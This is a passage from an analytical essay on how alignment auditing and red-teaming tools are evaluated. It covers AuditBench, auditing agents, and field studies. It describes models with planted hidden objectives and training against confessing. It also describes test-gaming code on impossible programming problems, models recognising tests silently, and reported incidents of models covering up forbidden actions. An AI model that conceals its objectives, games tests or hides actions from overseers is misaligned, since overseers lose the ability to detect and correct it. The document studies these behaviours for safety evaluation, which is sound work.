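People can't play the same auditing game twice, because after the first time they know the answer. Comparing different auditors is also hard, because they differ in ability. An AI agent can start afresh hundreds of times, with and without a tool, which makes a proper comparison practical.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes agents that replayed Marks and colleagues' game. A single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time, often because it fixated on an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Tools for reading the model's activations and for searching its training data were key to winning. However, the developers had improved the agent on the same game they used to test it, so it may do worse on a new model.

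Sheshadri and colleagues extended the approach to their 56 models. They tested an agent in 13 configurations. The baseline had ordinary chat, and each of the other 12 added a different tool. The agent made 16 attempts at every model, or 896 attempts per configuration.

| What the agent had in addition to chat | Success rate | Uplift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 35.5% | |
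| Text completion, in batches | 58.0% | +22.5 |
| Writing the user's messages, in batches | 53.2% | +17.7 |
| Prefilling, in batches | 51.6% | +16.1 |
| Any of these three, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% | −1.0 to −0.5 |
| Summaries of Petri's conversations | 30.9% | −4.6 |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% | −13.2 |

In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of replying in a chat. Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's answer. In the batch versions, a second AI model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them all and returns the results together. Honesty steering changes the model's activations to try to make it more honest. The agent then sees both the normal reply and the altered one.

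The three techniques gave no uplift when the agent used them one prompt at a time, so the benefit seems to have come from sending prompts in batches. But Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test batches of ordinary chat messages. An agent that could send the model 100 varied questions at once might have gained much of the same benefit without the techniques. That comparison would matter to a team choosing what to build, because sending ordinary questions in bulk doesn't require control over how the model's reply begins or who appears to be speaking.

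The averages also conceal how much depends on the training. Batch text completion succeeded 86.6% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confessing, and 82.6% on those with the tougher training. Each of the four kinds of training accounts for a quarter of the models, so the tool's average on models that had learned from conversations must have been:

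(4 × 58.0 − 86.6 − 82.6) ÷ 2 = 31.4%

This is below the baseline agent's overall average, probably because a model trained on documents easily produces similar text when given raw text to continue.

The hardest models had learned from conversations and then had the tougher training against confessing. On these, nine of the 12 tools did worse than the baseline, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. It is safer to conclude that none of the tools helped much than that nine did harm, because each configuration made 224 attempts at these models, too few to measure a difference of two or three points. All 12 tools also share one baseline, so if the baseline agent was slightly lucky, most of them would fall below it.

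Even 896 attempts are less evidence than they seem, because the agent made 16 attempts at each model. Repeated attempts show how reliably it finds the problem planted in that model, but the test has only 14 behaviours from which to judge how it might do on a new behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues also tuned their tools on models with six of those behaviours, which may have favoured the tools on nearly half the test.

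### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. In one test, a language model read a tool's outputs all at once and made ten guesses. In another, a judge given the right answer decided whether each output was strong evidence for it. The researchers found the tool-to-agent gap by comparing these results with the agent's, and they identified three causes for it.

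Agents often underuse good tools. They never used text completion in two thirds of the attempts where it was available. With prefilling, they often chose opening words that the model would probably have said anyway, which defeats the purpose. The batch versions avoid this problem because a single request produces up to 100 results.

Noisy tools can also distract the agent. Petri's summaries did this with a model that strongly favours animal welfare and withholds information from users who might harm animals. The agent identified this behaviour in 60 of 64 attempts with chat alone, but in only 37 with Petri's summaries. When it had the summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often. Petri's default scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, and in half of the attempts with summaries, the agent used its questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as whether the model wanted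 to preserve itself.

The same summaries helped with a model that defers to users even when they are wrong, raising the agent's successes from 17 to 41 out of 64 attempts. Petri's overall uplift of −4.6 points therefore combines large gains on some behaviours with larger losses on others. The figure also applies only to the first version of Petri with its default scenarios, which were not designed to cover these 14 behaviours. Treutlein and colleagues ran Petri with about 700 scenarios instead of 106, and had a person read the conversations.

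Honesty steering misled the agent in a different way. The altered models often falsely confessed to misbehaviour, and the agent pursued those confessions.

The remaining cause is that agents may have the right evidence and still not think of the right explanation. One model, when given an impossible programming problem, writes code that returns the answers the tests expect, then presents it as a complete solution. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into labelled features, found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This is a strong clue to anyone who already knows what the model does, but the agent didn't know, and asked general questions about puzzles and code. A judge who knows the behaviour can therefore make a tool look more useful than it is.

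The tools did sometimes enable agents to find a planted problem. Agents with chat alone rarely identified the model that favours Anthropic researchers, because it behaves normally unless a user mentions working there. None of the tools that use activations helped. But with the batch tool for writing users' messages, the model produced messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training had included many such users. This clue led the agent directly to a simple experiment, so it didn't have to make a difficult guess. It posed as researchers from different companies and compared the replies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts at one version of the model and 14 of 16 at another. But the tool worked because the model reproduced its training data, and a model with a naturally occurring flaw may have no such data to reproduce.

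### How the training method affects the result

Two models can show the same planted behaviour equally often and still differ greatly in how easy it is to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They produced 61 models, using up to seven training methods for each quirk, and adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it at similar rates, nearly all within six percentage points of a reference version. They then applied four tools that read or alter activations.

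The results varied widely between training methods. One method worked the quirk into data from a late stage of the model's original training, which is probably closer to how a real flaw would arise than adding it afterwards. For two of the four tools, these models were almost always among the two hardest to interpret. The researchers also had clean models learn a quirk by imitating the answers of a model that already had it. Activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in the imitators and 41.1% of the time in the models trained directly.

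Szablewski and colleagues found no consistent pattern from which to calculate a simple correction for unrealistic training. The ranking of the training methods changed with the quirk, the tool and sometimes the underlying model. Mixing in unrelated training data should have made quirks harder to find. For activation oracles, it made them easier to find in two of eight comparisons, harder in two and about the same in four. They recommend testing each tool on models made in many ways and reporting how often each model shows its quirk.

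Their models had only about a billion parameters, and an interest in submarines is very different from deception. AuditBench uses larger models and more worrying behaviours, but it doesn't equalise how often the different versions of a behaviour appear. Some of the variation it attributes to training may therefore come from some models showing their behaviour more often.

Planting a flaw can also damage the rest of the model. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that frontier models rarely contradict themselves across repeated answers, whereas models given narrow extra training often take incompatible positions on AI safety and other topics. An auditor who notices something odd about such a model may have found a side effect of the training rather than the planted flaw.

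Models that lose more of their abilities when a bias is planted may give a tool clearer clues or weaker ones. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) had an AI agent audit 163 models with a planted bias in medical reasoning, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. Among the models with this racial bias, those that had kept more of their medical accuracy gave clearer clues to it (a correlation of 0.49 for one of the tools). Among models with a gender bias, those that had kept more of their conversational ability gave weaker clues (−0.40). Wang and colleagues note that these are correlations, so something else about the training may explain them. The tools' usefulness also depended on the bias. All three tools that used the models' internals helped the agent find the racial bias, but honesty steering made it worse at finding an age bias.

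AuditBench has also drawn this kind of criticism. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) examined the versions of AuditBench's models built on Qwen, a different open model. The versions trained on documents mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker in 15.2% of 18,584 completions, although the instructions mentioned neither. In a sample of 300 of these mentions, 41% were unrelated to the prompt, and about half of those stated the model's hidden behaviour as if it were a documented fact.

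One of AuditBench's makers replied in the comments that the main results came from the Llama models and that the team had made little use of the Qwen models. That is a fair defence of the published scores, but it doesn't show that the Llama models are free of leaks. In another comment, independent researchers described a tool that looks for text to which a suspect model assigns a much higher probability than a trusted model does. They reported that an auditor using it identified AuditBench's hidden behaviours 73% of the time, more often than with any tool Sheshadri and colleagues tested. The independent researchers see this as a weakness of the test. A tool can apparently reach the top of the ranking by recovering training documents, and a model that had learned to deceive in some other way would have no such documents to recover.

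### Behaviour that nobody planted

The alternative is to test tools on behaviour that arose naturally, but then nobody knows the right answer. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) solved this problem by asking investigators to predict the result of an experiment. The researchers can run the experiment and see who was right, even if they can't fully explain the model.

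In one case, Google's open model Gemma-3-27B explained a piece of code and, in 26 of 30 attempts, described a function as returning numbers from 2 to 9 when it would return numbers from 2 to 11. The function's two inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". After the inputs were renamed "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in one of 30 attempts, so the names had evidently caused most of the errors.

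Karvonen and colleagues automated this kind of investigation. Their software collects 30 replies to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. One AI model picks out unexpected behaviour. An agent then edits the prompt in five to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit. Each usable experiment becomes a yes-or-no question about whether the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. The answer is yes if the rate changed by at least 50 percentage points and no if it changed by at most 15.

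Another agent, the predictor, reads the original conversation and the proposed edit and estimates the probability that the answer is yes. In the baseline condition, it has only this information. In the other conditions, it can also consult one of three tools up to five times: activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, or natural-language autoencoders, which describe an activation in ordinary words. The uplift is how much the predictions improve over the baseline.

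None of the three tools gave any uplift on either model studied. The main predictor was Claude Opus 4.8, and results were similar with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5 also searched overnight for better prompts and settings, without success. The tools did influence the predictors, sometimes leading them to the right answer and sometimes misleading them.

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. The natural-language autoencoder produced an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues think this explains why such tools do better on planted problems. If a model has learned to hide a secret word, an auditor can look in its activations for a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. When Gemma misread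 the code, the cause was in the prompt, so there was no such concept to find.

This is a good explanation, but the contrast it explains is smaller than Karvonen and colleagues suggest. They write that such tools have given "clear uplift" on models with planted problems. In AuditBench, however, sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model. The five tools that used activations raised the average success rate only from 40.2% to 46.9% even on the easiest type, and lowered it by between three and four points on models with the tougher training against confessing.

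Predicting an experiment also differs from auditing a model. The predictor starts with a behaviour and a suspected cause, while an auditor has to think of both. A tool that is little help in judging a suspicion might still help an auditor form one. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. In one, a model answered an English question in Russian because somebody had translated the questions in its training data but not the answers. They found that Claude Opus could guess all four causes from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases are very few, but published examples probably show a tool at its best.

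Predictors could read activations but couldn't change them or send the model new prompts, because that would have amounted to running the experiment instead of predicting its result. This excluded the batch tools that did best in AuditBench. The questions were also limited to behaviour whose cause a simple edit could reveal, which an auditor can investigate without any special tool. Karvonen and colleagues accept this, but argue that failure on these questions is a bad sign for harder ones, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested.

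### Stronger agents and human auditors

AuditBench's only investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Sheshadri and colleagues think the tool-to-agent gap may narrow as agents improve. This is plausible, since a better agent might use each tool more and recognise more clues. But a better agent would probably also find more with chat alone. An agent that scored 80% with chat alone could gain at most 20 points from any tool, less than the 22.5 Haiku gained from the best one. The ranking of the tools could also change, because the batch versions partly make up for an agent that doesn't think of enough prompts.

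Karvonen and colleagues' results suggest that a stronger agent can't make a tool useful if its output lacks the necessary information. They don't show whether a stronger agent could use good clues that Haiku failed to interpret. Testing this would require repeating AuditBench with a stronger investigator. The models, the agent and the scoring software are all public.

It is harder to say whether the results apply to people. Anthropic found that its agents sometimes lost track of a long investigation in ways that a person wouldn't, so it is cautious about concluding which tools would help human auditors. A person might also have seen at once that Petri's summaries were about the wrong subject. But people can accept a tool's mistakes too, as HAAC's participants may have done. Few people would also read 100 replies to find one clue.

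Researchers could test this with AuditBench's own models. A person can't audit the same model twice, but could audit several with different behaviours, using a tool on half of them. If 20 auditors each examined four models this way, there would be 40 audits with the tool and 40 without. That would give roughly an even chance of detecting an improvement from 35.5% to 58.0%, the largest in AuditBench, and almost no chance of detecting one of five percentage points. A reliable answer would take several times as many audits, which would be difficult for such a small profession to carry out even if each took only a few hours.

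## Studies of tools in everyday use

An auditing game ends when the investigator submits a report, but at work somebody then has to read the report, believe it and find time to change the model. In a field study, researchers observe a tool at work over weeks or months, among people who have other things to do and can often ignore it.

Only a long study can show whether people keep using a tool once it is no longer new. Usage logs are partial evidence, because people may open a tool every day only because a manager requires it. Following individual findings is more informative. Researchers can record who received each finding, whether they could reproduce it, what they changed, and whether the attack still worked afterwards. Two of the practitioners Park and colleagues interviewed wanted to make that last check.

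Field studies can also show what people stop doing to make time for a tool. A 12-minute laboratory session can't show this, because participants have no other work to give up. A red-teamer who spends an hour a day checking a tool's flags has an hour less for other work, perhaps for the unplanned exploration in which experienced people find failures that nobody had listed.

### WeAudit's three weeks

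Published studies of alignment tools rarely last longer than an afternoon. *WeAudit* (2025) reports one that lasted three weeks, although people used most of the tool's features only on the first day. WeAudit is a website where ordinary users look for bias in an image generator, Stable Diffusion 2.0, mainly by comparing the pictures from two prompts. One student saw nothing wrong with the pictures for "Pakistani people" until they appeared beside much better ones for "Indian people". Users fill in a form describing what they saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and the website posts the report on a forum.

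The participants were 45 students from two classes at an American university. After a ten-minute introduction, they audited the generator for 40 minutes and submitted 164 reports. They then had three weeks to discuss the reports on the forum in their spare time.

| Stage | People who took part |
|---|---|
| 40-minute audit | 45 |
| Commented during the next three weeks | 17 |
| Answered a survey four months later | 17 |

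The 17 commenters wrote 62 comments on 43 reports, and the other 121 reports got no discussion. Nine people wrote more than half of the comments, at least four each. Seven of these nine had submitted only one or two reports, and one of them enjoyed the discussion more than the auditing. A single session would probably have missed this group. A company could ask such people to review reports instead of writing them.

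The three weeks don't show whether the students would have kept auditing, because the researchers invited them back only to the forum. There was also no comparison group. In the later survey, 15 of the 17 respondents said the session had changed their awareness of how AI can cause harm, and about half had since looked for bias in AI systems themselves. But those 15 are 33% of the people who took part, and people who remembered the session fondly were probably more likely to reply.

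The tool had mixed success in broadening the search for harms. It displayed examples from expert audits, and students who viewed more of them reported more harms per prompt (a correlation of 0.77), but they often did so by submitting close variations on the examples. Although the tool also showed which topics other users had neglected, race and gender still made up 69% of the tags for affected groups.

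*WeAudit* then had 84 crowdworkers check the reports. On average, about 80% of a report's checkers could understand why its writer saw a harm. In a few cases the researchers understood the harm but most checkers didn't, possibly because few checkers belonged to the same group as the writer. A company that filtered reports by such a vote could lose the kind of findings it had asked outsiders to provide.

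Finally, ten practitioners who evaluate generative AI read the reports. All found the reports useful and could imagine using parts of the tool. Three had already advised on its design, and none had to act on a report about their own product. *WeAudit* acknowledges that this limits the findings and calls for studies inside companies. Several practitioners said they would prioritize harms that surprised other users, and one gave the reason that such harms might attract attention on social media. If companies set priorities this way, a tool could double the number of good reports but mainly help companies avoid embarrassment.

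### What organisations do with a finding

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who do red-teaming or work closely with it, including contractors, engineers, product managers and university researchers. More than half had been doing it for less than a year. Ren and colleagues trace many of the problems the interviewees described to organisational resistance, inertia and what they call "organizational mediocracy". Subtle risks to vulnerable users stayed invisible until after release, and companies marginalised some of the red-teamers who were themselves vulnerable.

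A tool might help with the first of these problems by suggesting attacks that reflect how different people use a product. It would do little about the second, since a junior contractor with excellent evidence may have no way to delay a launch. Ren and colleagues recommend red-teaming throughout development instead of only near the end. Software that makes tests easier to repeat could help with this, if managers schedule them.

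Ren and colleagues also draw on a distinction from organisational theory between a company safety policy that staff don't follow and one that they follow faithfully without achieving its purpose. Usage logs would reveal the first kind of failure but could make the second look like success.

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* shows how an organisation can lose part of a finding when recording it. The 22 interviewees design or evaluate the prompt datasets that companies use to test models. Some saw red-teaming as exploration and others as classification, depending on their professional background. They tended to think about risk without considering the user, the context or the type of interaction, although failures can develop over several messages or depend on the language. Suppose a red-teamer uses a new tool to find a failure that appears only after eight messages. If a colleague's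 dataset accepts only single prompts, the company's regular tests may never include that failure.

These interviews can't show how often such losses happen or whether a particular tool reduces them. Ren and colleagues also recruited their participants through social networks and personal referrals. The interviews are more useful for deciding what a field study should record besides usage, such as who can delay a release and what form a finding must take before anyone will test for it again.

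### What laboratories report about their own tools

AI companies can observe their own tools in use every day. It helps to separate three claims in their reports: staff use the tool, they found something with it, and somebody made a different decision as a result. Public reports give much better evidence for the first two claims than for the third.

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, said it was putting less effort into fully explaining how models work and more into research that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is the growing need to investigate incidents in which Claude and other models attacked real systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic also runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal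 activity into text, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

This is strong evidence of use, since a company has limited staff time for an urgent investigation, but weaker evidence of benefit. An explanation of an incident improves safety if it leads engineers to a fix they would not have made after reading the transcripts alone.

Lindsey does describe new evidence influencing one decision, the change in research priorities itself. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the safety document published with the model, reports that the model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These results made it more urgent to read models' internal activity directly. They show that measurements of models can change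 what a team works on, but they don't show how well the interpretability tools work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains a similar change that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a year earlier.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that their tool helped diagnose safety problems in Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers used it to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and they supported these findings with other methods. Good behaviour in a test is less reassuring if the model recognises the test. To show that the tool changed a decision, one would also need to know what Anthropic would have done without it.

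Individual successes don't show how a tool performs across a whole set of problems, so they are consistent with Karvonen and colleagues' finding that such tools did not improve predictions of experimental results.

Reports of daily use are often most informative when staff complain. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls sparse autoencoders valuable for studying worrying behaviour but "unwieldy" for studying transcripts. Even a short transcript can produce thousands or millions of feature activations, many of them about things like syntax. The researchers tried averaging the model's activity over each turn, which leaves far fewer features to read. An AI judge preferred the new features as descriptions of a turn 77% of the time. But when it used features to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the new ones and 95% with the old ones. An auditor using the new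 features would save reading time but lose some detail.

Anthropic has also compared a tool with an existing practice in real operations. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal, set in February 2026, to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. A bug bounty pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find. Anthropic compared its automated system with the bounties it ran on its biological-weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September, and declared the goal complete in October.

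The comparison has two strengths. Anthropic chose the baseline in advance, and hundreds of outsiders competing for money are much harder to beat than a beginner with an empty chat window. But Anthropic also judged the result, and its criterion, whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate", leaves room for interpretation. A better total also wouldn't show that the system could replace the bounty. If the system found 30 jailbreaks and the bounty found 20, with only five in common, a company that cancelled the bounty would miss the 15 that only the bounty found.

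A company could easily collect evidence about how a tool affects its decisions. Before reading the tool's results, the people responsible for a release could write down what they intend to do and why. Afterwards they could record any change to that plan and whether another method had already revealed the same problem. A year of such notes would still reflect their own judgement, but would be far better evidence than a statement that the tool was useful.

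### METR's trial of AI coding tools

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial in 2025 that offers a good design for testing alignment tools at work. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they already contributed to. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random, for each task, whether they could use AI.

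The programmers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and after finishing, they believed the reduction had been 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

Random assignment made the two sets of tasks similar on average, each programmer worked under both conditions, and the tasks were real work that somebody needed. The programmers misjudged how the tool affected their speed even though they had done the tasks themselves. Regular users may also be wrong about whether a tool helps their audits, since the quality of an audit is much harder to judge than time. One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, questioned how cleanly the study had measured the slowdown but found it plausible, and agreed that the result should make people less confident when they feel faster.

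The slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools and may not describe later ones. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI reduced the time tasks took by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones. The confidence intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so neither result rules out no effect. Becker and colleagues think the true benefit was probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most were missing from the experiment.

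A growing number of programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

A study can underestimate how much time AI saves if programmers withhold tasks on which it helps. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time for four of them but doesn't affect the rest. AI would reduce the total from 20 hours to 16, a saving of 20%. If the programmer withholds two of the four tasks on which AI helps, the remaining eight take 16 hours by hand and 14 with AI, so the measured saving is only 12.5%.

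Other problems made the results harder to interpret. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people too. Participants were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Some worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they couldn't say exactly how long a task had taken.

METR has since run a study in which every participant used AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them all eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Because the task was fixed, participants couldn't withhold tasks they would hate to do by hand. But the result covers only one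 task, and it measures the advantage over an older model, not over working without AI.

Surveys can't easily fill the gap. In a survey on AI use that METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported a median threefold increase in speed. They estimated that in March 2025 AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable. METR measured the slowdown during a period that included that month, although it studied different people and measured speed rather than value. METR's own staff, who knew how wrong such estimates had been, reported smaller gains in value than any other group.

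A red team could adapt the original trial by listing the topics it plans to test over the next two months, such as medical advice or private data, and randomly choosing which ones to test with a new tool. A colleague who didn't know which topics had been chosen could check the findings. The team should run the trial soon after getting the tool, since red-teamers who come to depend on it may also refuse to work without it. As in any within-subjects comparison, ideas learned from the tool could carry over to the other topics.

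### Surgical checklists in eight hospitals and in Ontario

The World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist is a safety tool that seemed to work extremely well in its first large study and hardly at all when a whole health system adopted it. The surgical team pauses to confirm details such as the patient's identity, the operation and any allergies, and later to check that no sponge or instrument is missing.

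Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, studied 3,733 patients before and 3,955 patients after eight hospitals around the world introduced the checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared the three months before 101 hospitals adopted checklists with the three months after. Each period included more than 100,000 operations.

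| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals: deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Eight hospitals: complications | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Ontario: deaths | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Ontario: complications | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Deaths nearly halved in the eight hospitals. In Ontario, both changes were small enough to be due to chance. The confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. Ontario may therefore have had a worthwhile benefit, but almost certainly not one as large as the eight hospitals reported.

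Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher, argued in an editorial accompanying the Ontario study that many teams had probably not really used the checklist. Hospitals reported very high compliance, but ticking the boxes is easier than stopping to talk. On this view, the eight hospitals did better because their staff had chosen to take part and had help in changing how they worked.

The early study could also have exaggerated the benefit. It had no comparison hospitals, so any other improvement during the same period would have been credited to the checklist. Staff also knew that researchers were watching. Ontario's hospitals started with less room to improve. In the early study, deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0% in the four lower-income hospitals and from 0.9% to 0.6% in the four higher-income hospitals, where the drop could be due to chance. The Ontario study also relied on administrative records,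 which can miss complications that a trained observer would notice.

Both explanations may be partly right, because the studies answer different questions. The Ontario study shows what happened when hospitals across a wealthy health system adopted a checklist under a reporting requirement. A health minister needs to know that, but it doesn't show how the checklist affects the results of a team that uses it carefully. Similarly, if an AI company required every team to run an auditing tool before release, its records might show perfect compliance even if nobody read the results.

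### Staggered rollout and difference-in-differences

A company can learn more about a new tool through a staggered rollout, in which teams start using it at different times and those still waiting serve as a comparison. Every team eventually gets the tool, which makes the plan easier to accept than a trial in which some teams never do.

Suppose three red teams record how many confirmed failures they find each quarter. These figures are invented:

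| | Winter | Spring | Summer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 20 | 32 (with tool) | 39 (with tool) |
| Team B | 18 | 25 | 32 (with tool) |
| Team C | 15 | 22 | 24 |

Team A found 12 more failures in spring than in winter, and a simple before-and-after comparison would credit the tool with all 12. But teams B and C each found seven more without it, perhaps because the company had released a less reliable model. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the group with the tool:

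(32 − 20) − (25 − 18) = 12 − 7 = 5

The estimated effect is five extra failures found. The method compares changes in the teams' counts, so the estimate isn't biased by team A already finding more failures than team B in winter. The method assumes that without the tool, team A's count would have risen by as much as team B's. Nobody can observe this directly, but several earlier quarters in which the two counts rose and fell together would make it more believable.

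When team B gets the tool in the summer, its count rises by seven. Team C's rises by two, which again gives an effect of five. But team A's count also rises by seven, because its members are getting better at using the tool. Using team A as the comparison would therefore give an effect of zero. It is safer to use a team that hasn't yet started using the tool, such as team C.

The teams that start first are often the keenest, with a manager who cares about testing and time to learn new software, so they might have improved faster even without the tool. Choosing the order at random largely solves this problem if there are enough teams. With three teams there are only six possible orders, so even a useless tool has a one in six chance of getting the order that makes it look best. With five teams starting one at a time, there are 120 orders and the chance is below 1%.

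Red teams also affect one another more than hospitals do. If team A's discoveries lead to fixes in a model that all three teams test, the others will have fewer failures left to find, and the tool will look better than it is. If team A shares its best attacks, the others will find more, and the tool will look worse. Teams that test separate products would give a clearer answer. Changes that affect only one team can also distort the comparison. If an experienced red-teamer joined team A in the same month as the tool arrived, subtracting the other teams' results wouldn't remove that person's effect.

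*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen et al., 2015) reports a trial that introduced the surgical checklist to five groups of surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals, one group at a time in random order. Complications occurred in 19.9% of operations without the checklist and 11.5% with it. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could be due to chance. The random order makes it less likely that a general improvement in surgery explains the drop in complications, so the trial is better evidence for careful use of the checklist than the original eight-hospital study. It was much smaller than the Ontario study and doesn't show that a mandate would work.

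The method can also show where a gain disappears. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used it to compare software companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Their data cover 718 firms and about 300 million events, such as code changes and meetings, from January 2021 to March 2026. They assume that without the tools, early adopters would have followed the same trends as later ones. They argue that this is plausible because the time companies spend on approval and pilot tests varies for reasons unrelated to their growth.

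After firms adopted AI agents, programmers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. But firms didn't complete significantly more of their planned work, and Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviewers had become the bottleneck. They took longer, wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of the changes.

A red-teaming tool could easily have the same effect. If it doubles the number of reports but the same two engineers have to reproduce them, the queue will grow and serious failures may wait behind trivial ones. If researchers counted only the red team's findings, the tool would look like a success. To notice the bottleneck, they would also have to measure how long reports wait, how many lead to a fix, and whether incidents after release fall.

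### Dropout and unpublished failures

People who find a tool useless tend to stop using it, so a study of its remaining users will exaggerate the benefit. Suppose a company gives a tool to 20 red-teamers. Eight keep using it, and each finds three more failures a month than before. The other 12 give up after spending time learning it, and each finds one fewer. Among the remaining users the tool seems to add three failures a month, but the average effect of giving it to all 20 people is:

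(8 × 3 − 12 × 1) ÷ 20 = 0.6

Researchers can avoid this mistake by comparing everyone who was offered the tool with everyone who wasn't, whether or not they used it. This measures what a company gets by offering the tool, but not the benefit to committed users, which may also matter to a company that can predict who they will be. Researchers should also ask people who stopped using the tool why they did, since they may have found a fault that the others have learned to tolerate.

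Whole trials can go unreported in a similar way. A company that tries an auditing tool for three months and abandons it has little reason to tell anyone, and the tool's vendor has even less. Published accounts therefore come disproportionately from organizations that kept using the tool.

Outside researchers with good access can only partly correct this. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that it said could help other developers move faster. That concern may have been justified, and nothing suggests that Anthropic was hiding a failed tool. Still, readers have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence that METR itself said could often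 be read in several plausible ways.

Announcing a trial before it starts makes a failure harder to hide. Anthropic did this with its automated red-teaming system by publishing the goal and the deadline almost eight months before declaring success. If the system had lost to the bug bounty, outsiders would at least have known to ask what happened. A company could do the same for an auditing tool, without revealing any vulnerabilities, by saying in advance which teams will try it, for how long, and what result would persuade the company to stop.

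## Choosing and checking outcome measures

A company that decides in advance what result would make it drop a tool also has to decide what to measure. The options range from immediate effects of using the tool, such as practitioners' satisfaction, to later ones, such as harm after a model's release. The immediate effects are quick to measure but can improve without any model becoming safer. Later effects matter more, but they take longer to measure and depend on much besides the tool.

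### Satisfaction and time

Satisfaction ratings are worth collecting because they help predict whether practitioners will keep using a tool. But they can rise even if the tool doesn't improve safety work, because the tool is new, because its maker is asking the questions, or because it agrees with its users. For example, a red-teaming tool that praised every attack would probably get good ratings.

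Time per task measures only part of the effort involved. A tool can reduce it by making people faster, but also by encouraging them to submit drafts they haven't read. Time per confirmed failure is harder to distort, provided it includes the time colleagues spend checking reports. If a tool saves a red-teamer an hour a day but takes up an hour a day for each of two engineers, the work takes more time overall. Computing resources also matter. *UNIFUZZ* (2020), which presents a platform for comparing programs that search software for bugs, notes that a program that finds twice as many bugs may not be better if it needs hundreds of times the computing resources.

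### What counts as an attempt

The attack success rate (ASR) measures how often a set of attacks produces the targeted failure. Of the 22 practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, 20 saw red-teaming as a search through possible prompts, an approach that relies on ASR, coverage and diversity.

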